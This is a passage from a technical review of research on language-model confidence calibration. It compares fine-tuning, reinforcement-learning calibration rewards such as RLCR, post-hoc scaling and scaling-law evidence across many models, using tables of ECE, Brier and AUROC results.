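The three models improved in different ways. Llama's ECE fell by more than 90%, but its AUROC rose only slightly, so most of the gain came from more accurate percentages rather than better separation of right and wrong answers. Platt scaling might have achieved much of that with the same graded answers. Before training, Ministral's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and afterward it was the best of the three. An order-preserving correction such as Platt scaling could not have done this, so the training must have taught the model to use information that its stated confidence had not reflected. Qwen remained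 badly calibrated, so the method doesn't work equally well on every model.

ConfTuner can also train one model to estimate whether another's answers are right. Li and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.1 8B, which is cheap to retrain, to assess GPT-4o's answers. Across five sets of questions, Llama's estimates were better calibrated than the confidence GPT-4o itself stated, with an average ECE of 0.10 compared with 0.16. They were only slightly better at identifying errors, with an average AUROC of 0.63 compared with 0.59.

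The training also carried over to confidence expressed in words. Li and colleagues asked the trained Llama model, with no further training, to say "high", "medium" or "low" instead of giving a percentage. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.72, compared with 0.59 for the original model. This suggests that it had learned more than a habit of writing certain numbers.

Li and colleagues also tested the trained model in a cascade, where GPT-4o revised the 100 to 400 answers in which the smaller model was least confident. With the same number of revisions, choosing answers by the trained model's confidence instead of the original model's raised accuracy by up to 9.3% on HotpotQA and up to 5.5% on TruthfulQA.

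### Repairing calibration after preference training

Xiao and colleagues worked with token confidence instead. They took four open assistants that had become overconfident after training on human preferences and fine-tuned them on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and two other datasets. They measured ECE and accuracy on 2,000 other questions from the same datasets and compared the results with those from temperature scaling.

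| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, fine-tuning | Accuracy before | Accuracy, fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3% | 65.1% |

Fine-tuning gave all four models a lower ECE than temperature scaling did, though the difference was large only for Llama. It also slightly improved accuracy. Xiao and colleagues also calculated a version of ECE that covers the probabilities of all four options, including those the model didn't choose. On that measure, temperature scaling, which adjusts only a single constant, did better for every model. For OLMo, for example, the error was 0.036 with temperature scaling and 0.080 with fine-tuning.

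Xiao and colleagues call their method calibration-aware fine-tuning, but the version in the table uses only ordinary cross-entropy loss on the correct option. They left out a calibration term because adding one made little difference. The result shows that developers can restore calibration with simple fine-tuning, but it supports the training-objective view at least as much as the separate-skill view.

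A second version also trained the models to predict the text of the questions. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 85% for three of the models and to 60% for Vicuna. ECE was between 0.05 and 0.10, higher than with the simpler method, even though this version did include a calibration term.

Xiao and colleagues explain this with a theoretical limit, which is the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated model could have under current methods. A model below the limit can become calibrated without losing accuracy, while a model above it can't be perfectly calibrated. They think preference-trained models are usually below the limit and that heavier fine-tuning can push them above it. The limit applies to what training can reach, so it doesn't rule out keeping the answers of a model above it and correcting the model's confidence afterwards.

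Training on the calibration term alone reduced ECE almost to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing among four options. Training for calibration alone can have this effect because the easiest way for a model to become calibrated is to treat all answers as equally likely, like the model that gives every birthday the same probability.

### A small model beside much larger ones

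Wu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a weak model can be as well calibrated as a strong one. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning, then compared it with much larger commercial models that they simply asked to state their confidence.

After the failed attempt with random thresholds, they had the model state a confidence p with each answer. For any threshold t, the answer counts as given if p is at least t, and otherwise as an abstention. They rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which makes the same choices worthwhile as the original penalty but keeps it from growing without limit. Averaging this reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

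reward = c − (p − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model earns a point for being right and loses its Brier score. With 80% confidence, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one costs 0.64. A wrong answer with 10% confidence costs only 0.01. RLCR, the method of Damani and colleagues, also combines these two parts. Wu and colleagues' derivation shows that the combination prepares a model for every threshold at once, so users can choose their own threshold later.

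They also tried estimating confidence without having the model state it. The reinforcement learning algorithm they used, PPO, trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward the model will earn. If only right answers earn a reward, the critic's prediction at the end of an answer estimates the chance that the answer is right. Ordinary training produces this estimate as a by-product.

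The main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. Lower is better for both SmoothECE and the Brier score. The Brier skill scores are calculated here from the published accuracies and Brier scores.

| Model | Accuracy | SmoothECE | Brier score | Brier skill score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.599 | −1.90 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded only for right answers | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.518 | −1.25 | 0.79 |
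| Qwen3-4B, trained to state confidence | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.161 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-4B, critic's estimate | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.141 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.431 | 0.387 | −0.56 | 0.70 |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.164 | 0.241 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.04 | 0.71 |

The trained model solved far fewer problems than GPT-5, but its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better. Their SmoothECE differed by only 0.02, which means little on 100 problems. Judging by the skill scores, GPT-5's confidence was hardly more useful than stating its overall accuracy every time, while the trained model's confidence was considerably more useful than doing the same with its own accuracy.

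The commercial models also differed in calibration in ways that accuracy can't explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini solved about the same share of problems, yet Gemini's calibration error (SmoothECE) was more than twice as high. Wu and colleagues found that stated confidence followed accuracy in o4-mini and GPT-5 but hardly at all in the other large models they tested.

On easier competition problems from AIME 2024, the model trained to state its confidence had a SmoothECE of 0.03 and an accuracy of 75.5%. The version rewarded only for correct answers had a SmoothECE of 0.22 and an accuracy of 70.5%. On AIME 2025, their SmoothECE values were 0.08 and 0.30, respectively.

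These results are strong evidence that a small model can learn calibrated confidence on the kind of problem it trains on. They don't show that size is irrelevant, because Wu and colleagues didn't give the larger models the same training, and GPT-5 might improve just as much with it. The commercial models also date from 2025, and their successors may state their confidence differently.

Wu and colleagues' headline figure makes the small model look more reliable than it is, because it measures only how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when a model can abstain, averaged over all thresholds. On a logarithmic scale, the gain was 0.81 for one version of the small model and 0.21 for GPT-5. If the logarithms are natural, the small model improved from about 0.6 right answers per wrong one to 1.4, still below GPT-5, which improved from 2.1 to 2.6.

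Wu and colleagues also trained versions that attach a confidence to each step of a solution, although the reward still depended only on the final answer. One version used the lowest confidence of any step as the confidence in the whole solution, which encourages the model to give its weakest step a low confidence. With GPT-5 judging whether each step was correct, this version had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini had a lower SmoothECE (0.13 against 0.26), but 89% of its steps were correct, compared with 54% for the small model. Wu and colleagues attribute Gemini's lower SmoothECE to this accuracy, since Gemini's confidence in a step was almost unrelated to whether the step was right.

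Wu and colleagues trained their models only on mathematics, so SimpleQA's factual questions tested whether calibration is a general skill. They say their model's calibration error on SimpleQA was on par with that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their boldest claim is that this proves calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge.

| Model | Accuracy | SmoothECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
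| Qwen3-4B, original | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to state confidence | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-4B, critic's estimate | 3.1% | 0.665 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.56 |
| Grok-4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.84 |

The trained model matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini was very poorly calibrated on these questions. Grok-4 was clearly better than both, and GPT-5 was better still. The AUROC results support Wu and colleagues more. Training on mathematics made the small model better than Grok-4 at separating right from wrong answers on factual questions. But its stated confidence was far too high. If it was overconfident throughout, its confidence averaged about 50% on questions where it was right 6% of the time.

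SimpleQA also provides a practical test of OpenAI's Māori example. Wu and colleagues repeat the argument that a model can judge its own answers most easily when it is almost always right or almost always wrong. A model that can answer only one SimpleQA question in seventeen is close to the small model that knows no Māori. Stating 6% confidence every time would have made it almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.055 instead of 0.341. Its low accuracy should have made calibration easy, but even after calibration training on mathematics, its stated confidence was still far too high.

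## Whether larger models are better calibrated once their accuracy is allowed for

Suppose three models state 90% confidence in every answer they give. The first gets 50% of its answers right, the second 70% and the third 90%. Their confidence is identical, but most scores rank the third model far above the first:

| Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier skill score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
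| 50% | 0.40 | 0.41 | −0.64 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.5 |

The third model's confidence still doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Its accuracy has simply reached the 90% confidence it gives every answer, and if its accuracy rose to 95%, its ECE would rise again, to 0.05. The Brier skill score also improves, even though it compares each model with a baseline whose confidence always equals that model's overall accuracy. Only AUROC shows that the confidence is equally uninformative in all three models.

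Larger models usually get more answers right, which alone can make them seem better calibrated. To show that size itself helps, researchers need evidence that larger models' confidence also differs, for example by being lower where they are often wrong or by better separating right answers from wrong ones.

Larger models are sometimes no better calibrated even before their accuracy is allowed for. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared smaller and larger models from the same families on questions about medical images. The larger models tended to be more accurate, but calibration error fell in eight of fifteen comparisons and rose in the other seven. It rose in five of the nine comparisons between models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and models with 30 billion or more. Since the models were heavily overconfident at every size, this suggests that confidence rose about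 as much as accuracy did.

### Stated confidence in small models

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Jianru Shen of the University of Montana tested eleven open assistants from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with a letter and gave its confidence as a whole number. The test used 1,271 school science questions from ARC-Challenge and 617 questions from TruthfulQA. Shen first shuffled the TruthfulQA options, because the correct one always came first and a model that always chose the first option would have got full marks.

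Median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 at every size, and the Qwen2.5 results show what this does to ECE:

| Parameters | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC sum | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 83% | 22.4% | 0.631 | 86% |
| 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 88% | 42.9% | 0.412 | 84% |
| 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 98% | 59.0% | 0.389 | 98% |
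| 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 92% | 69.2% | 0.211 | 90% |
| 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 94% | 78.5% | 0.129 | 91% |

The sums add each model's accuracy and ECE. For a model that is overconfident at every level, the sum equals its average confidence. For any other model, it is an upper limit on average confidence. On ARC, the largest Qwen model was 58 points more accurate than the smallest, but its ECE was only 47 points lower. If both were overconfident at every level, the largest model's average confidence was about 11 points higher, which would have made calibration worse if accuracy had stayed the same. Between the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, ECE on ARC rose slightly even though accuracy improved by more than eight points.

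Shen repeated part of the test on three models with a reworded prompt. Their median confidence on TruthfulQA stayed between 0.90 and 0.95, while their accuracy ranged from 27% to 78%, so the high confidence doesn't seem to come from the original prompt's wording.

There is some evidence that size helped in another way, by making the models' confidence more informative. In the Qwen family, AUROC rose with size from 0.52 to 0.66 on ARC and from 0.48 to 0.63 on TruthfulQA. But on ARC, AUROC barely changed in the Llama family, and Gemma 3 12B had an AUROC of only 0.51 despite getting 89% of the questions right.

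Shen also looked for the temperature that best corrected each model's confidence. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 0.97 on ARC, which leaves a stated confidence of 95% almost unchanged, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which lowers it to about 58%. For Gemma 3 4B, it was 3.24 on ARC and 57.8 on TruthfulQA. Even at a fixed size, then, the correction a model needed varied greatly between datasets. A claim that a model of a certain size is well calibrated means little unless it specifies the questions the model was tested on.

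### What a correction can and can't fix

Part of the study is a proof that temperature scaling can't calibrate some small models at all, because it never lowers a confidence from above 50% to below it. If a model always states more than 50% but gets fewer than half its answers right, no temperature can bring its ECE below

0.5 − accuracy.

Qwen2.5 0.5B got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right, so the lower limit on its ECE was 0.276. The best temperature left its ECE at 0.283. In eight of the 22 combinations of model and dataset, the temperature search reached its maximum of 100, which turns almost any stated confidence into roughly 50%.

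Platt scaling doesn't have this limit. On ARC, it reduced the ECE of Gemma 3 1B from 0.687 to 0.030, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.262. After Platt scaling, ECE was between 0.015 and 0.116 for all the models, with no clear trend by size. Fitting two constants to 200 graded questions removed most of the difference in ECE between small and large models. But Gemma 3 1B was still right only about a quarter of the time, and its AUROC was still 0.52.

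Shen then asked whether a confidence threshold chosen on 200 questions could guarantee a low error rate on new questions of the same kind. If 20 of 200 answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 10%, but we can only be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 14%. The method uses an upper limit like this one, and makes it stricter to account for trying several thresholds.

With a maximum error rate of 20%, only Qwen2.5 14B on both datasets and Qwen2.5 7B on ARC qualified. On ARC, the 14B model qualified while answering 99.8% of the questions, almost entirely because of its accuracy. On TruthfulQA, it had to abstain on more than half the questions, which cut its error rate from 21.5% to 14.2%, and that improvement depended on its confidence. No model qualified at a maximum error rate of 10%, not even Qwen2.5 14B on ARC, where only 8% of its answers were wrong. A larger calibration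 set might have changed that result.

### Stated confidence in frontier models

The most recent public figures for leading commercial models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions written by specialists. Scale AI asks each model to state its confidence and publishes a calibration error alongside accuracy. This is a root-mean-square version of ECE, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the company's figures as of 18 February 2026:

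| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4% | 46% | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 89% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77% | 82% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% | 84% |

Average stated confidence can't be higher than the sum in the last column. From Nova Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy rises by about 42 points and calibration error falls by 30. The sum stays between 80% and 96% and is highest for the most accurate model. This resembles the small Qwen models, where confidence stayed high and accuracy rose towards it.

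Among the stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro are the closest in accuracy. Claude's calibration error is 3 points lower and its accuracy is 2.8 points higher, so the difference in accuracy is enough to explain the difference in calibration. Accuracy doesn't explain all the differences between models, however. The three weakest models are within about a point of each other in accuracy, but their calibration errors vary by 6 points. Gemini's accuracy is 11 points higher than Claude's, but its calibration error is also 4 points higher, so it must be more confident than Claude or its calibration must vary more between confidence levels.

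None of this isolates the effect of size, because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the number of parameters in these models, and each company trains its models differently. Some answers in the exam's key may also be wrong, which would make a model look overconfident when it confidently gives the right answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and that the exam's team partly replicated this finding.

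Newer models have higher accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5. Calibration errors for these models or their successors don't appear to be public. If they are published, they could be lower just because accuracy is higher. A model with 55.5% accuracy that stated 100% confidence every time would have a calibration error of 44.5%, which is lower than any in the February table.

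### Sampled confidence

Nakkiran and colleagues measured sampled confidence, the share of a model's repeated answers that agree, and plotted calibration error against accuracy for every model they tested. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't disclose how they trained their models. For base models that answered without reasoning first, they saw no correlation between accuracy and calibration error on any of their four datasets.

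Higher accuracy alone can't produce this result. The weak base models' answers varied enough that their confidence was roughly as low as their accuracy. If they had been as confident as the strong models, their calibration error would have been much higher. A model that gives the same answer every time, for example, has a calibration error of 1 − accuracy, which is 0.95 at 5% accuracy but only 0.20 at 80%.

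In other settings, some combinations of model type and reply style were mostly overconfident and others mostly underconfident, so Nakkiran and colleagues plotted the two groups separately. In the overconfident group, which included many assistants, calibration error had little relation to accuracy, except that it could not exceed 1 − accuracy. A more accurate assistant therefore has less room to be overconfident, which seems to explain most of its advantage in calibration.

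The underconfident combinations showed little correlation either, except that calibration error tended to fall as accuracy approached 100%. It doesn't have to, since a model's most common answer can be right every time even if the model gives it in barely half of its attempts. Nakkiran and colleagues aren't sure the fall would hold up in further tests.

Accuracy is an imperfect measure of scale, because a recent small model can be as accurate as an older large one. Differences in training could therefore hide an effect of size in the plots. But the plots show no sign that more capable base models are better calibrated in this sense.

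### Token confidence and longer answers

Earlier studies of the probabilities that models assign gave mixed results. *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration* (Dan and Roth, 2021) compared pretrained transformers, the type of network language models use, of different sizes across a wide range of tasks. On data like their training data, smaller models were calibrated about as well as larger ones, and often better. On unfamiliar data, larger models tended to be better calibrated.

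Larger models' higher accuracy might explain why they are better calibrated on unfamiliar data. In a hypothetical example, a small model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on such data, and a large model's falls from 92% to 75%. If neither model's confidence changes, the small model's overconfidence increases much more. Calibration error alone isn't enough to distinguish this case from one in which the larger model lowers its confidence on unfamiliar questions. On familiar data, correcting confidence after training reduced calibration error for models of every size.

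The length of the answer also matters. In *LITCAB*, Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023) tested open models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters on eight tasks that called for phrases, sentences or paragraphs. For phrases and sentences, they used the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the model's confidence. For paragraphs, they used a language model to split the text into separate claims and find the words that expressed each one. They calculated confidence from those words and, in most cases, had GPT-4 check the claim against Wikipedia.

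Within the LLaMA and Llama 2 families, the largest model was better calibrated than the smaller ones when the answer was a phrase. Accuracy also rose with size on these tasks, so it may explain part of the improvement. When the answer was a sentence or paragraph, the largest LLaMA model was no better calibrated than the smaller ones.

GPT-2 XL, an older model with only 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower ECE and a lower Brier score than much larger models, including LLaMA 30B. Its accuracy was worse, but it was seldom overconfident, particularly when it was wrong. Low accuracy may have improved its Brier score, as it did for Llama 3 in Chinese, but that effect can't explain the lower ECE, which is better evidence that a small, weak model can be the better calibrated one. (GPT-2 XL couldn't take the paragraph tests, because the prompts were too long for it.)

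Liu and colleagues also built a calibration method, LitCab, that adds one trained layer to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. The layer has less than 2% as many parameters as the original model. Across the eight tasks, LitCab cut the average ECE of Llama 2 7B from 0.137 to 0.093.

Base models may have little calibration error to reduce by increasing their size when they predict ordinary text. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) recalibrated the next-token predictions of 45 base models from four groups, which lowered the loss on new text by less than 0.34%. The models could still have had calibration errors of several percentage points, because correcting errors of that size may lower loss only slightly. But the result limits how much of the advantage of larger models could come from better calibration.

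In their analysis, a larger model can still have a much lower loss than an equally well-calibrated smaller one, because it has more information about the next token. A model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency in the language is perfectly calibrated, but it misses everything the context reveals about the next token. The avoidable part of a calibrated model's loss consists entirely of this kind of missing information.

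### Entropy calibration

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, by Cao, Valiant and Liang, tests whether a model's entropy equals its average log loss on human text. Entropy is the model's average uncertainty about the next token as it writes, and log loss is the loss used in pretraining. A model that gives two tokens 50% each has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69, while one that spreads its probability evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.08.

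If a model's entropy as it writes is higher than its log loss on human text, the model is more uncertain than its performance justifies. Its writing tends to become incoherent in that case, and repetitive if the entropy is lower than the log loss.

This differs from calibration on questions in three ways. No answer is marked right or wrong, so accuracy can't distort the result as it distorts ECE. The definition compares two averages, so too much uncertainty in one place can cancel too little in another. It also tests a model on text it has written itself. A model's next-token predictions can be well calibrated on human text and still fail this test, because every odd word the model writes becomes part of the text it has to continue.

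Cao, Valiant and Liang tested 19 base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters on Wikipedia passages, short stories and programming problems. They described error as proportional to model size raised to an exponent. The last column shows how much larger a model would have to be to cut the error tenfold, if its training data grew in proportion.

| Models and material | Exponent | Increase in scale for a tenfold cut |
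| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 and Pythia, prose | about 0 | no increase is enough |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, prose | about −0.13 | about 50 million times |
| Llama 2 and Pythia, code | about −0.2 | about 100,000 times |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, code | about −0.35 | about 700 times |

Larger models write better text than small ones, but on prose they accumulate errors at a similar rate.

Cao, Valiant and Liang suggest that rare words cause this. In a simplified model, writing goes off course whenever the program produces a token that it saw only once in training. The chance of this is proportional to

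m^(1/α − 1),

where m is the amount of training data and α describes how quickly words become rarer as one goes down a list ordered by frequency. For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0. More data makes some rare words familiar but also introduces new rare ones almost as fast. For code, α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33, close to the measured values. Cao, Valiant and Liang acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish the link firmly.

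Post-training reduced entropy but increased log loss, and in the largest models it left entropy too low. The paper also proves that a developer could, in principle, correct entropy without increasing log loss, given a reliable way to predict how uncertain the model will be later in the text. The procedure requires too much computation to be practical, but it shows that a model could write varied text without this error.

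Results on entropy calibration are good evidence that a model's ability can improve a great deal while one kind of calibration hardly changes. We can't infer much from them about whether a user can trust a stated confidence of 80%, because entropy calibration doesn't involve confidence in an answer.

### Comparisons at equal accuracy

The most direct way to allow for accuracy is to compare small and large models at the same accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) argues, with a theoretical analysis and experiments, that ECE and the Brier score give unfair comparisons when accuracy differs. It compares small and large models in three ways designed to control for accuracy, using several model families and ways of measuring confidence. Many apparent advantages in calibration shrank substantially, and the model with the better ECE or Brier score was often no longer ahead. This is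 strong evidence against trusting those scores for such comparisons, but it doesn't mean that small models are better calibrated in general.

The small-model study also contains some pairs of models with accuracy within about two points of each other:

| Dataset | Smaller and larger model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0%, 75.8% | 0.229, 0.164 | 0.55, 0.54 |
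| ARC | Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B | 87.9%, 89.2% | 0.043, 0.068 | 0.58, 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B | 42.9%, 41.6% | 0.412, 0.425 | 0.50, 0.47 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 1.5B, Gemma 3 4B | 42.9%, 41.2% | 0.412, 0.541 | 0.50, 0.53 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B | 69.2%, 67.1% | 0.211, 0.262 | 0.58, 0.64 |

In the five pairs of models matched on accuracy, the larger model had a higher ECE in four and a lower AUROC in three. However, the models in each pair come from different families, and the smaller one is always a Qwen model, so the results may reflect differences in training.

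In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, larger models had worse Brier scores even when accuracy was held constant. The paper kept only the questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, that its three models answered alike. All three were right on 54.3% of the roughly 1,400 questions left, so the Brier score's uncertainty term can't explain the trend.

The selection of questions might explain this, though. Suppose a small model is right on 40% of all questions and always states 70% confidence, while a large one is right on 60% and always states 90%. Both are overconfident by 30 points. If they are right on 70% of the questions where they agree, then on those questions the small model looks calibrated and the large one looks overconfident by 20 points. Agreement with a stronger model is better evidence that an answer is right than agreement with a weaker one, so selecting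 questions this way tends to favour the weaker model.

Removing some of the stronger model's right answers until the two accuracies match would cause a similar problem. A perfectly calibrated model that always states 80% confidence would look 30 points overconfident if enough of its right answers were removed to lower its accuracy to 50%.

A more convincing test would compare models of different sizes that had the same training data and post-training. Researchers could match accuracy by comparing a small model at the end of pretraining with an earlier checkpoint of a larger one, on the same full set of questions. They could also give the larger model harder questions, provided they judged difficulty by other models' performance. Either way, they would need to report average confidence, ECE and AUROC. A lower ECE for the larger model at equal accuracy would show that size improves calibration.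 If only its AUROC were higher, its confidence would better separate correct answers from wrong ones, but a simple correction might calibrate both models equally well.

Such a test matters most for token confidence on multiple-choice questions, where the case for scale is strongest. Zhu and colleagues didn't include AUROC in their comparison of Pythia models, and in Kadavath and colleagues' tests, the larger models that judged their own answers better were also more accurate. For stated confidence without calibration training, accuracy explains most of the apparent benefit of size in the small models and probably much of it in the frontier models. The existing plots of sampled confidence for base models that answer directly cover a wide range of accuracy and show no benefit from size.

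## Whether calibration can be trained without loss of accuracy

Developers can always protect accuracy by leaving a model's answers unchanged and correcting its confidence afterwards, or by training a separate predictor such as CoCal. Making one model both accurate and calibrated through the same training is harder. Researchers have tested this mostly on reasoning models, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes these models more accurate but does not reward calibration.

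### What RLVR does to confidence

Standard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives reward only for correct answers. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know", and a wrong answer gets the same reward whether the model states 10% or 100% confidence.

Confidence tends to rise under this reward, even though the reward doesn't directly favour high confidence. Damani and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA before and after RLVR. The last column below is the sum of accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE). This sum equals the model's average confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level.

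| Test | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | Before RLVR | 39.7% | 0.53 | 93% |
| HotpotQA | After RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 100% |
| Six other datasets | Before RLVR | 53.3% | 0.40 | 93% |
| Six other datasets | After RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 100% |

On HotpotQA, ECE fell only because accuracy rose by 23 points. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose. Average confidence seems to have gone up by about seven points in both cases.

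Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked this change during training. As Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics with RLVR, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and varied less and less. They attribute this to the reward. A model can get the maximum reward on a question by putting all its probability on a single correct response, although dividing it among several correct responses would earn just as much. A model that has become certain on its training questions tends to be equally certain on similar new ones, where its response may be wrong.

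RLVR also has little room to improve calibration, because it can only strengthen responses that a model already produces. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) examined responses from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters before RLVR, and concluded that RLVR could only reinforce responses in which the model already assigned a high probability to its final decision. In the same paper, supervised fine-tuning improved accuracy less than RLVR did but produced much better calibration.

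RLVR doesn't always raise confidence, though. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, also used it to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The model's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 70.6% and its ECE fell from 0.472 to 0.199, so its average stated confidence probably stayed at about 91%, still above its accuracy.

### Adding calibration to the reward

RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, is the method that Damani and colleagues developed at MIT. Its reward, which Wu and colleagues also derived from abstention thresholds, is correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence:

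reward = c − (q − c)²,

where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

To check whether a model could gain by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0%, suppose an answer has probability p of being right. Its expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

The last term disappears when q = p, so stating the true probability is best for any answer. The expected reward is then p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns an expected reward of 0.36, one with a 40% chance earns 0.16, and deliberate nonsense earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove both points. The reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability, so calibration does not reduce accuracy at that optimum.

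Similar rewards don't have this property. The table shows the expected reward for honest confidence under four rewards.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Brier penalty alone | Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | Correctness plus log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.24 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
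| 90% | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the Brier penalty alone, an honest answer at 60% scores −0.24, so a deliberately wrong answer at 0% is better. Adding a reward for correctness to a logarithmic score isn't enough to fix this. At p = 0.3, the expected reward is

0.3 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.7 × ln 0.7 ≈ −0.31,

and the model would again do better to answer wrongly on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for other proper scoring rules, but only for those with bounded penalties. The logarithmic penalty has no limit.

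### RLCR's results

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each question and makes those with above-average reward for the group more likely. Each response contained reasoning, an answer, an analysis of the answer's uncertainty, and a stated confidence. The training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. These included both of the paragraphs needed to answer the question in a third of cases, one in another third, and neither in the rest, so the model often had to answer without all the evidence it needed.

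The paper compared RLCR with methods that leave the RLVR model unchanged and estimate its confidence separately. One was a classifier, a second model of the same size trained to judge the RLVR model's answers. Another was a probe, a simple linear formula applied to the RLVR model's internal state.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy, six other datasets | ECE, six other datasets | AUROC, six other datasets |
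| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLVR and probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR removed nearly all the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. On the other datasets, it was slightly more accurate than RLVR and had less than half the ECE, although its ECE of 0.21 is still large. The classifier did almost as well on HotpotQA without changing any answers, but it requires training and running two large models. Its AUROC was also clearly lower than RLCR's on the other datasets.

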